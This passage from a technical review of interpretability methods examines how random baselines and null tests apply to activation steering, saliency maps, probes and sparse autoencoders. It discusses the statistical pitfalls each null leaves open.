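Among the 960 random directions, those more closely aligned with the tested direction also had larger effects on average. Directions with a cosine near 0 had 29 per cent of the tested direction's effect, compared with 73 per cent at 0.30 and 85 per cent at 0.49. A cosine of 0.30 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so a direction can differ greatly from the tested one and still produce most of its effect. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and they pool families of directions that also differ in other ways. Even so, they show that outperforming isotropic directions is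 not enough to identify one direction as the representation of the concept.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, found a similar gap between two nulls. Models read that an expert favoured one wrong option, answered a multiple-choice question, then explained their answer. In the strongest case, editing the activations along a direction that encoded the expert's option changed the explanation more than editing along random directions with the same covariance as the activations. But a direction fitted with scrambled option labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the fitting procedure accounts for most of the effect. Luo and colleagues' result suggests that the scrambled direction may instead have pointed partly along the real one. The cosine between the two directions would help distinguish these possibilities.

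### One hundred and nine operating points

Raj (2026) tested steering more widely in *How Far Can You Steer?*, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. For each behaviour, in both directions, a program chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping estimated losses on three general benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. This produced 109 distinct settings, which Raj calls operating points. On new questions, steering shifted the probability of the relevant answer in the intended direction by 0.124 on average.

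Raj compared each operating point with 20 random directions of each of three kinds. The label-shuffled kind uses random signs, like Luo and colleagues' third family. Combining the results for the four models gives these totals:

| Control | Mean shift | Operating points above the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched | 0.001 | 105 of 109 (96.3%) |
| Label-shuffled | 0.001 | 79 of 109 (72.5%) |
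| Disruption-matched | 0.003 | 92 of 109 (84.4%) |

Label-shuffled directions can have a near-zero mean shift even when their individual shifts are large, because they point away from the tested direction as often as towards it, and the positive and negative shifts cancel out. In Llama 3.1, the shuffled directions averaged 0.003 and the tested directions 0.088, but the tested directions exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled ones at only 53 per cent of operating points. At the other points, at least one of the 20 shuffled directions did as well or better.

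With 20 draws, the p-value for one operating point cannot fall below 1/21, or 0.048. The 97.5th percentile of 20 values normally lies between the two highest, so a random direction would exceed it between 5 and 10 per cent of the time instead of the nominal 2.5 per cent. Raj therefore presents these percentages as descriptive, not as significance tests. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 0.05, at least 104 of the 109 operating points would have to beat all 20 of their random directions before any counted as significant. Neither the label-shuffled nor the disruption-matched results reach 104.

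The combined evidence is much stronger than the evidence for any one operating point. If steering directions were no better than random ones, about 5 to 10 of the 109 operating points would exceed the percentile, but at least 79 did. However, the operating points aren't 109 independent tests, because they come from only 28 directions, one for each combination of model and behaviour.

### When there is only one random direction

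Jung and colleagues' main experiment used a single random direction for comparison. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of a 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3.1, to predict whether the next event in a story would be social, then steered the model along the learned direction. At the two highest strengths, steering raised the share of social events by 17 and 26 percentage points, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it by 24 and 33 points.

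The random direction, which had the same length as the learned one and was at right angles to it, lowered the share by 6.6 and 7.8 points, so the measured effect of steering depends on the baseline. At the highest strength, steering towards social events raised the share by 26 points compared with no steering and by 34 points compared with the random direction. Steering away from them lowered it by 33 points compared with no steering and by 25 points compared with the random direction.

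These differences have p-values below 0.001, but the tests used 100 stories per condition and only one random direction, which Jung and colleagues themselves call a limited control. The tests show that the result would probably hold for other stories with the same directions, but not how far other random directions would move the share. If the units are directions rather than stories, a comparison with a single random direction cannot give a p-value below 1/2.

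Comparing steering with a single random direction can give a misleading result. In Luo and colleagues' larger sample, isotropic directions had an average effect of 1.12, but one in twenty exceeded 2.35. A researcher would report that steering was nearly four times as effective as a random direction after drawing an average one, but less than twice as effective after drawing one at the 95th percentile.

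### The letter C or the label "expected"

Some directions beat random ones convincingly but do not represent the intended concept. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had four models classify behaviour as taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer. The researchers built their steering directions from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then changed what the letters stood for without rebuilding the directions.

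The table shows how far steering moved the models towards the intended label and towards the letter that originally stood for it. Each figure is a change in log-likelihood, minus the average change from five random directions of the same length.

| Meaning of A, B and C | Shift towards intended label | Shift towards original letter |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
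| Expected, normal, taboo | 0.02 | 3.19 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | −0.33 | 3.00 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | −0.97 | 3.07 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 0.56 | 3.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 2.18 | 4.13 |

With the original letter assignments, the effect of steering exceeded that of random directions by 4.63. When A and C were swapped, the average shift towards the intended label disappeared, but the shift towards its original letter remained. The steering directions therefore mostly encoded which letter to choose. Testing more random directions would not have revealed this, because they do not systematically shift the output towards either the label or its letter.

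The 0.02 is an average over four models and three pairs of labels, so individual shifts could still differ from zero. For taboo and expected, the exchange makes the shift towards the label exactly the opposite of the shift towards the letter, and shifts for the other pairs can offset it.

The effect arose largely because Gao and colleagues recorded the activations after the model had read the list of options, just before it answered. When they recorded them before the list, the letter effect fell by 98 per cent. They also built directions from all six letter assignments and averaged them. The averaged directions produced smaller gains with the original letters (1.26 instead of 4.62) but larger gains when the models answered with the label words (3.91 instead of 2.85).

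On another dataset, in which models judged actions as bad, ok or good, steering followed the labels more than the letters in all five alternative assignments, so the problem is not universal. Researchers therefore need to check each direction by changing the answer format.

### What each null leaves open

A clear win over each kind of random direction excludes a different explanation:

| Null | What a clear win rules out |
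|---|---|
| Norm-matched | Any push of this length has the effect |
| Disruption-matched | Any equally disruptive push has the effect |
| Main subspace or matched covariance | Any direction typical of the activations has the effect |
| Label-shuffled | The same pairs and procedure have the effect without consistent labels |

A direction that outperforms label-shuffled directions may still not represent the concept its labels were meant to capture. In Luo and colleagues' pairs, the less sycophantic answer always began with "No" and the other with "Yes". Randomly flipping the sign of each pair scrambles sycophancy and the opening word together, so the test cannot distinguish a direction for honest disagreement from a direction for "No".

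Luo and colleagues examined this with 64 facts, each presented once with the user wrong and once with the user right. They tested two models with two ways of scoring answers, giving four cases. Steering improved the score in all four when the user was wrong, which is the result a sycophancy study would normally report, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right. That pattern fits a general tendency to oppose the user better than a tendency to correct mistakes.

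Results also change when models write freely instead of choosing between fixed answers. In the test with 64 facts, only Qwen passed in both versions, and only when it chose between complete answers. When human raters judged free text, only the other model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, passed. Raj found that steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised hallucination scores in free text, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a 0-to-4 scale. Gao and colleagues tested a published refusal direction that had a large effect on multiple-choice answers, but found no increase in refusals when the models wrote freely.

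Steering experiments also leave open whether a model uses the direction when nobody is steering it. Removing the direction and measuring what changes would test this. When Eftekharizadeh did this in Qwen3-1.7B, the model of the activations accounted for 94 per cent of the variation between prompts that named different options. Yet erasing the direction moved the explanation by 0.0000, with an interval of about 0.003 either side, on a scale where changing the expert's choice counts as 1. This shows that a direction can encode a fact very accurately at a point where erasing it has no measurable effect. It does not prove that the explanation ignores the expert, because Qwen3-1.7B may carry the same information by another route.

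## Saliency maps and probes on networks with random weights

In the tests described so far, researchers kept the trained network and varied the explanation. Researchers have also randomised the network's weights, mainly to test saliency maps (image attributions displayed as pictures) and probes (small classifiers that extract information from a network's activations).

### Scrambling a network from the top down

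*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports tests on a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The researchers gave the output layer new random weights, then the layer below it, and so on down to the input, and recomputed the saliency maps after each step. The ImageNet classifier took 17 steps. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

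They compared each new map with the original in several ways. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels by importance. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, and another measure compares the directions of their edges.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same even when no learned weights remained. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM's map by guided backpropagation's.

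For integrated gradients, and for a simpler method that multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the rank correlation of absolute scores stayed high. With signed scores, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. An invented example with four pixels, two of them black background, shows how this happens:

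| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Value × gradient, trained | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | −0.60 |
| Gradient, random network | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Value × gradient, random | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.40 |

The gradients are unrelated, but multiplying them by the pixel values sets the background to zero in both maps. The rank correlation between the maps is 1 when pixels are ranked by absolute value and −1 when they are ranked with their signs. Over many random networks, the signed correlation averages zero. A viewer who looks only at where the maps are bright would take both for explanations of the same object.

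Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. These networks fitted the training data without learning the true relationship between images and labels. Gradients and Grad-CAM again gave clearly different maps from those for networks trained on the true labels, while guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence.

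Saliency maps from a network with random weights can resemble the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a one-layer network that slides a 3-by-3 filter over the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine units around the pixel are active. The pattern of active units is constant in a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges show up in the map even if the filter is random.

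These results are similarity scores, not p-values. To get a p-value, a researcher could make 19 randomised networks, compute the average similarity of each of the 20 networks' maps to the other 19, and check whether the trained network's map has the lowest average. Even a tiny change in the map could produce that result if it were consistent, so the size of the change would still matter.

### Images with only one object

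A saliency map can change little when a network's weights are randomised, even if the method works correctly. In the digit images, the digit is the only object, so a random network may respond to it too, and a correct map of either network would highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to a different part of the image than a random one.

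In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of five classes. Guided backpropagation then gave different maps for trained and random networks. In the espresso example, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map covered both photographs.

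Yona and Greenfeld show these differences in example maps, without similarity scores. A few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights altogether. But they don't make its maps of ordinary digits more informative, because a random network still produces nearly the same maps for those digits. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass it on the new tasks.

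### Why noisy maps score well

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the randomisation check can rank methods in nearly the opposite order from a faithfulness test. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, blurred the 30 regions that each method ranked highest, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation did clearly better than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among each unit's inputs. In the randomisation check, guided backpropagation did worse than the three gradient methods.

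Part of the explanation lies in how SSIM treats noise. For two patches A and B, one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.04 and C is 0.0009. Identical patches then score 1, and unrelated patches score 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01. A method that drew a fresh map of random noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect result, since the check rewards low similarity. Gradients in deep networks vary so sharply from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise, which helps them in the same way.

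Randomising only the top layers leaves the lower layers intact, so the network still computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the untouched lower layers and g is the random upper ones. If φ does not respond to a patch of lake in the background, the output cannot respond to it either, whatever g is, so a faithful map has to stay blank there.

Strong signals also tend to survive random weights. Binder and colleagues consider a unit that receives two equally large groups of inputs through random weights, where every input in the strong group is at least five times any in the weak group. They prove that when the strong group's total is positive, the weak group's total matches or exceeds it at most about 6 per cent of the time. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, even the outputs can stay similar after randomisation. When they randomised single layers of such a network,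 its scores for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. If randomisation barely changes a network, a faithful explanation should stay similar too.

The blurring test favours layer-wise relevance propagation, which Binder and other members of the team helped to introduce in 2015. The arguments about noise and surviving layers do not depend on that result. Faithfulness tests also give conflicting results, since guided backpropagation did no better than random pixels in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the weights. They recommend the randomisation check only as a yes/no test, because among methods that pass, a larger change does not mean a better explanation.

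### Two repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the check rather than restrict its use. Two of them had worked on the 2022 critique. Their "smooth" version averages the maps from 50 slightly noisy copies of an image before making the comparison, and randomises the layers from the input upwards. Averaging raised the similarity scores of gradient methods considerably but hardly changed those of guided backpropagation. The largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one ImageNet network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise explains only part of the original differences.

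The "efficient" version drops similarity altogether. It sorts the scores in a map into bins and computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. The result is

(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained),

where the random network has no learned weights left. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.4, the score is 0.2. With this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, the reverse of the original finding.

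Hedström and colleagues included random attributions as a baseline. These usually came last or nearly last, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of layer-wise relevance propagation ranked slightly lower. The efficient version scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 settings on a reliability test like the one Eiras-Franco and colleagues used, although neither exceeded 0.74 out of 1. The outputs of all ten methods changed to some degree when the weights became random, so all ten pass the yes/no test.

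A histogram records how often each pixel score occurs, but not where. If randomisation moved every bright pixel to a different place and kept the scores, the map would change completely, but the efficient version of the test would still return zero. It would also return zero for an edge detector, which ignores the network's weights, so a low result doesn't show whether randomisation changed the map.

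Both forms remain in use. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies the efficient version to remote-sensing images. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) uses the original test but shuffles the weights within a layer, keeping their values. The structure in its maps disappeared as soon as the first layer was shuffled.

### Probes and control tasks

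A probe is trained on labelled examples, so high accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned as much as what the network has. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes used the activations at each word to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags it had.

They kept the network and randomised the labels. In their control task, every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Dog" might always count as a preposition and "the" always as a verb. The tags say nothing about grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define

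selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech. The largest can also memorise most of the arbitrary tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the 1,000-unit probe was slightly more accurate with random labels than with real ones (93.0 against 92.3 per cent).

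Hewitt and Liang also probed a network that used ELMo's word vectors but whose layers for combining words had never been trained. The linear probe's accuracy was 96.3 per cent on this network and 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the untrained layers and 31.4 for the second layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer depend less on recognising individual words.

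*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as a sign that a network genuinely encodes a property. But untrained layers had a selectivity of 20.6, so high selectivity does not show that the layer under study contributed to the encoding. The word vectors may already carry the property.

Critics have questioned the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the task is unlike natural language and ideal for pure memorisation, because it gives each word one fixed tag, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method reached 74.5 per cent accuracy on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. This small gap made it seem the least selective method tested, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore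 questions whether success on random labels always comes from the probe alone.

A control task can also isolate a property other than word identity. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat the second control, so they detect something about success besides position. The average margin was 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect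 prediction scores 1.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found small regions of the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional content. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

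*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) takes its name from that study and uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a complete analysis returns an explanation of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Its simplest example uses BERT with random weights. In each layer, some of the main directions of variation correlate with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at p < 0.05. These correlations are weak, and correcting for multiple tests should remove them, as it would have in the salmon study.

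Such a correction does not help when a random network truly scores well. A probe on random activations may predict sentiment far better than guessing, and collecting more sentences will only make the result more statistically significant. The result has to be compared with those from other random networks. The paper cites similar findings for saliency maps, circuits and sparse autoencoders.

From these cases it argues that an explanation is an estimate, like an estimated effect in a medical trial. Researchers should state which questions the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error over those questions,

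L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) over questions q,

where D measures the difference between two answers. A probe answers questions about which label goes with which activations, and D is its classification error. If several incompatible explanations have the same lowest error, as in the network with two redundant pathways, the paper recommends reporting all of them. It regards this lack of a unique answer as the deeper problem, and missing corrections as the easier one.

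### Three probes and 100 random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats three probing experiments to show how a test against random networks works. Each experiment gets a p-value by comparing linear probes on a trained network with the same probes on 100 randomised copies of it.

| Probe's target | Network | What was randomised | Layers above the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences | BERT | All weights | None |
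| Parts of speech in 500 sentences | BERT | All weights | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | All layers after the embeddings | Final layers |

Every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin on sentiment, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. With a threshold of 0.05, this means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one at each layer. The trained network's advantage grew towards the later layers, so the result does not prove that training made no difference.

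Probes on random networks predict sentiment well because word choice indicates much of a sentence's sentiment. A random network assigns "excellent" and "awful" different random vectors. Averaging the vectors over a sentence preserves some information about which words it contains, and a linear probe can learn which features of the average are associated with praise.

For parts of speech, the middle layers scored above the null, but by much less than they scored above a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

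The third experiment kept Pythia's embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before its layers process them. The probe explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the places' coordinates from these alone. Perhaps tokens in place names indicate a language or region, though the paper did not test this. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered the figure to about 38 per cent by the last layer. The trained layers did only slightly better, but the difference at the last layer was about 25 standard deviations of the random scores, far too large to be chance. The trained layers therefore preserve or build spatial information that random layers lose.

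Layers that failed may still carry the information. Suppose a probe reaches 80 per cent on a trained layer and 79 per cent on typical random networks, where guessing would score 50 per cent. The trained layer clearly carries information about the label, but the 30-point gap over guessing includes information that was already available in the words. The one-point gap over random networks bears on what training added. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about parts of speech, and suggests a target that cannot be read linearly from the tokens as a useful contrast.

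A layer that passes the test does not necessarily use the information. The paper cites work showing that probes can find features that a network inherits from its embeddings and never uses.

### What each null keeps

The three experiments use two nulls, and the paper lists several more. Each null preserves different properties, so a probe can pass a test against one and fail against another.

| What is randomised | What stays | Question |
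|---|---|---|
| All weights | Architecture and inputs | Does training matter at all? |
| Layers after the embeddings | Learned embeddings | Do the later layers add anything? |
| One block of layers | The rest of the network | Does the finding depend on this block? |
| Axes of one layer's activations (by rotation) | All distances and angles | Does the finding depend on particular units? |
| Labels | The trained network | Do activations and labels go together at all? |

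A partly trained copy of the network is a further option, which can show when during training a result appeared.

The sentiment probe on a random BERT would easily pass the test with shuffled labels, because the network's activations correlate with sentiment. That test therefore cannot detect this kind of misleading result. Hewitt and Liang's control task also randomises labels, but it gives each word the same random tag in every sentence, which lets a probe do well on new sentences by memorising words. With ordinary shuffling, nothing the probe memorises helps on new sentences, so its accuracy falls to chance.

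Rotating the activations does not give a useful test for most linear probes. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations h, with weights w. If a rotation Q turns h into Qh, the weights Qw give the same output. They have the same length as w, so a penalty on that length is unchanged too. Every rotated copy therefore ties with the original, and the p-value is 1 however much the network has learned. Rotation suits tests of claims about single units, such as the claim that a particular neuron responds to place names, because it mixes that neuron with all the others.

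Most of these nulls require little compute. Rotating activations, resetting one block and shuffling labels require no retraining of the network and at most one more run over the inputs. A probe must be retrained for each draw, but a linear probe takes little compute to train.

### Objections and limits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the fixes so far for failures of interpretability methods, such as smaller probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. This is its reply to one of the five rival positions it discusses, which is that better methods will fix the failures without any general appeal to statistics.

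Realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, which research should recover. The paper argues that uniqueness therefore matters most to them, because they need evidence that singles out this algorithm. Others would choose the simplest of several equally good explanations. The paper accepts simplicity as a criterion, but it can't settle the choice when two explanations are equally simple, as with the two redundant pathways.

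A fourth position treats explanations as descriptive statistics of the function a network computes, with no causal claims. This is compatible with the paper's view for questions about what a network outputs, but not for claims that a certain component carries out a certain step. Finally, pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps with a practical task. The paper largely accepts this, and adds that a benchmark of usefulness also needs a null and a measure of uncertainty.

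The probing experiments show that guessing is too easy a baseline and that random networks are a better one. They do not test the programme's claim that explanations are not unique, which rests on the two-pathway example and on other studies that found many incompatible circuits for one behaviour. A researcher can therefore use random networks as a baseline without accepting the wider theory.

According to the paper, its approach does not apply to exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them, or to studies of how well people understand an explanation. It also does not cover systems that researchers cannot describe as a causal model with a fixed distribution of inputs.

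## Sparse autoencoders compared with partly random ones

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to split another network's activations into simpler parts, called features. The autoencoder has its own weights, so a researcher can randomise either the network under study or part of the autoencoder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network, and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder. In both studies, several standard scores stayed surprisingly high.

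### From activations to features

The method assumes that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few directions at a time. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

z = f(Wx + b) and x̂ = Σ zⱼdⱼ + c.

The first formula is the encoder, which determines how strongly each feature j is active. The function f sets most features to zero. The second formula is the decoder, which stores a direction dⱼ for each feature and adds up the directions of the active features to reconstruct x. In the simplest version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|zⱼ|, where the second term penalises activity. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues used vectors of 2,304 numbers and autoencoders with 73,728 features. In their most detailed comparison, about 160 of these features were active for a typical token.

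Researchers usually score the result in four ways:

- Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces.
- For automated interpretability, one language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, for example as "names of sports teams". Another model uses the description to predict which other texts activate the feature.
- Sparse probing picks the feature that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately a classifier can work from that feature alone. Guessing scores 0.5.
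- Causal editing copies feature values from one word to another, say from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for Parisians.

### Features from networks with random weights

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the normal model and three random versions. The first random version had the weights from before training. For the second, they redrew every weight at random but kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. The third was the same as the second but kept the trained embeddings. They also included a control that had trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

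Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder for automated interpretability. Across model sizes, random networks scored much closer to trained networks than to the control. Reconstruction scores showed broadly the same pattern. Consistent word identity therefore seems to be enough for a good score, much as it let probes on a random BERT predict sentiment. They repeated the runs with five random seeds for the smallest model only.

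Commenters in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, blamed the evaluation, because features that respond to a single token are the easiest to describe and random networks produce many of them. The commenters also pointed out that Anthropic had tried random weights on a one-layer model in 2023. Its researchers found many single-token features but could make little sense of the others.

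Heap and colleagues' own data support this objection. They measured the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens, which is zero if the feature responds to a single word, such as "small", and higher if it responds to many words. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks but stayed low in random ones. Only trained networks produced features that responded to varied words and still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained networks. The paper's later title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describes a failure of the metric.

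### Three partly frozen autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and restricted what the autoencoder could learn:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction, but the cosine with its random starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or more. The encoder learns here too.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

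The table gives averages over three seeds for one design, BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest feature activations across a batch of tokens.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines match trained autoencoders on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The soft-frozen decoder produced the interpretability and editing scores, as well as the reconstruction score of 0.79. A different baseline, the frozen decoder, produced the probing score. The main text gives the interpretability score as 0.88 instead of 0.87.

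No single baseline comes close to the trained autoencoder on every score. The frozen decoder scores 0.17 below it on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.06 below it on probing. Comparing the trained autoencoder with the best baseline for each score is therefore a harder test than comparing it with any one baseline.

The frozen decoder's directions also contain some information about the network, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them with the same covariance as real activations. With directions drawn uniformly at random, explained variance was only 0.43.

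### Scores that ignore the decoder

Sparse probing and automated interpretability use only the feature activations, which the encoder computes. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes sparse probing as an encoder-only metric. The frozen decoder's result of 0.69 therefore shows that an encoder can learn useful features while its decoder is random, but not that random features are as useful as learned ones.

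The frozen encoder is a more relevant baseline for these two scores, and it did worse. It scored significantly lower than the trained autoencoder on probing, by 0.08, and only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability. Its probing score of 0.64 is still well above guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the number of features, because some of the 73,728 will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

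*SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, also used a random encoder. It kept the 24 strongest activations per token for both the autoencoder and the random directions, and compared equal numbers of features. The autoencoder's features scored higher.

### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

At the limit, a cosine of 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees), 36 per cent of a direction's squared length is at right angles to its random starting direction, and training can point that part towards any concept at right angles to the start. This can raise the direction's cosine with such a concept from 0 to 0.6. By comparison, cosines between random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a standard deviation of only about 0.02. In Luo and colleagues' steering experiment, even partly aligned directions had most of the tested direction's effect.

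Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary concept's direction has a probability below 1 in 10³¹⁵ of lying within reach of any decoder direction. This rules out an exact match but not partial alignment, which may be enough to edit the model's output.

They also tried tighter limits. The table adds their results for a fully frozen decoder whose starting directions they drew in the same way.

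| Minimum cosine | Largest angle | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | any | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues point out that probing and editing scores change little when the minimum cosine similarity to the decoder's random starting directions is set between 0.80 and 0.95. But the fully frozen decoder scores much lower on editing, and letting its directions move by up to 18 degrees closes about three quarters of the gap to the trained autoencoder. Small learned adjustments therefore improve editing substantially, and a soft-frozen decoder is closer to a restricted trained decoder than to a random one.

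Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 because they had noticed that an ordinary autoencoder's decoder changes little early in training. After a tenth of the training steps, its cosines with the starting directions were still concentrated near 0.8, yet explained variance had already reached 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end. They take this as evidence that autoencoders improve through small adjustments without discovering new directions. But if ordinary training moves the directions only about that far, a limit of 0.8 barely restricts it, and it is unsurprising that the restricted and ordinary autoencoders score similarly.

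### "Not significantly better" and "equivalent"

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders of two designs, at three network layers, with five frozen variants of each. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 on sparse probing and in 20 on causal editing. A few of these wins were against a frozen decoder that failed to train, with an explained variance of zero. Even so, the counts are hard to reconcile with the claim that the frozen baselines match the trained autoencoder.

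Each side had three seeds. A permutation test on six scores cannot give a one-sided p-value below 1/20, so the smaller p-values depend on the t-test's assumption that scores are normally distributed.

The 19 non-significant results for probing and editing do not show that the autoencoders perform equally well. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain, such a result can mean that there is no meaningful difference or that the data are too few or too variable to reveal one. An equivalence test separates these cases in three steps:

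1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin m, the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Test the null hypothesis that the trained autoencoder is better by at least m, and separately the null hypothesis that it is worse by at least m.
3. Declare equivalence only if both tests reject.

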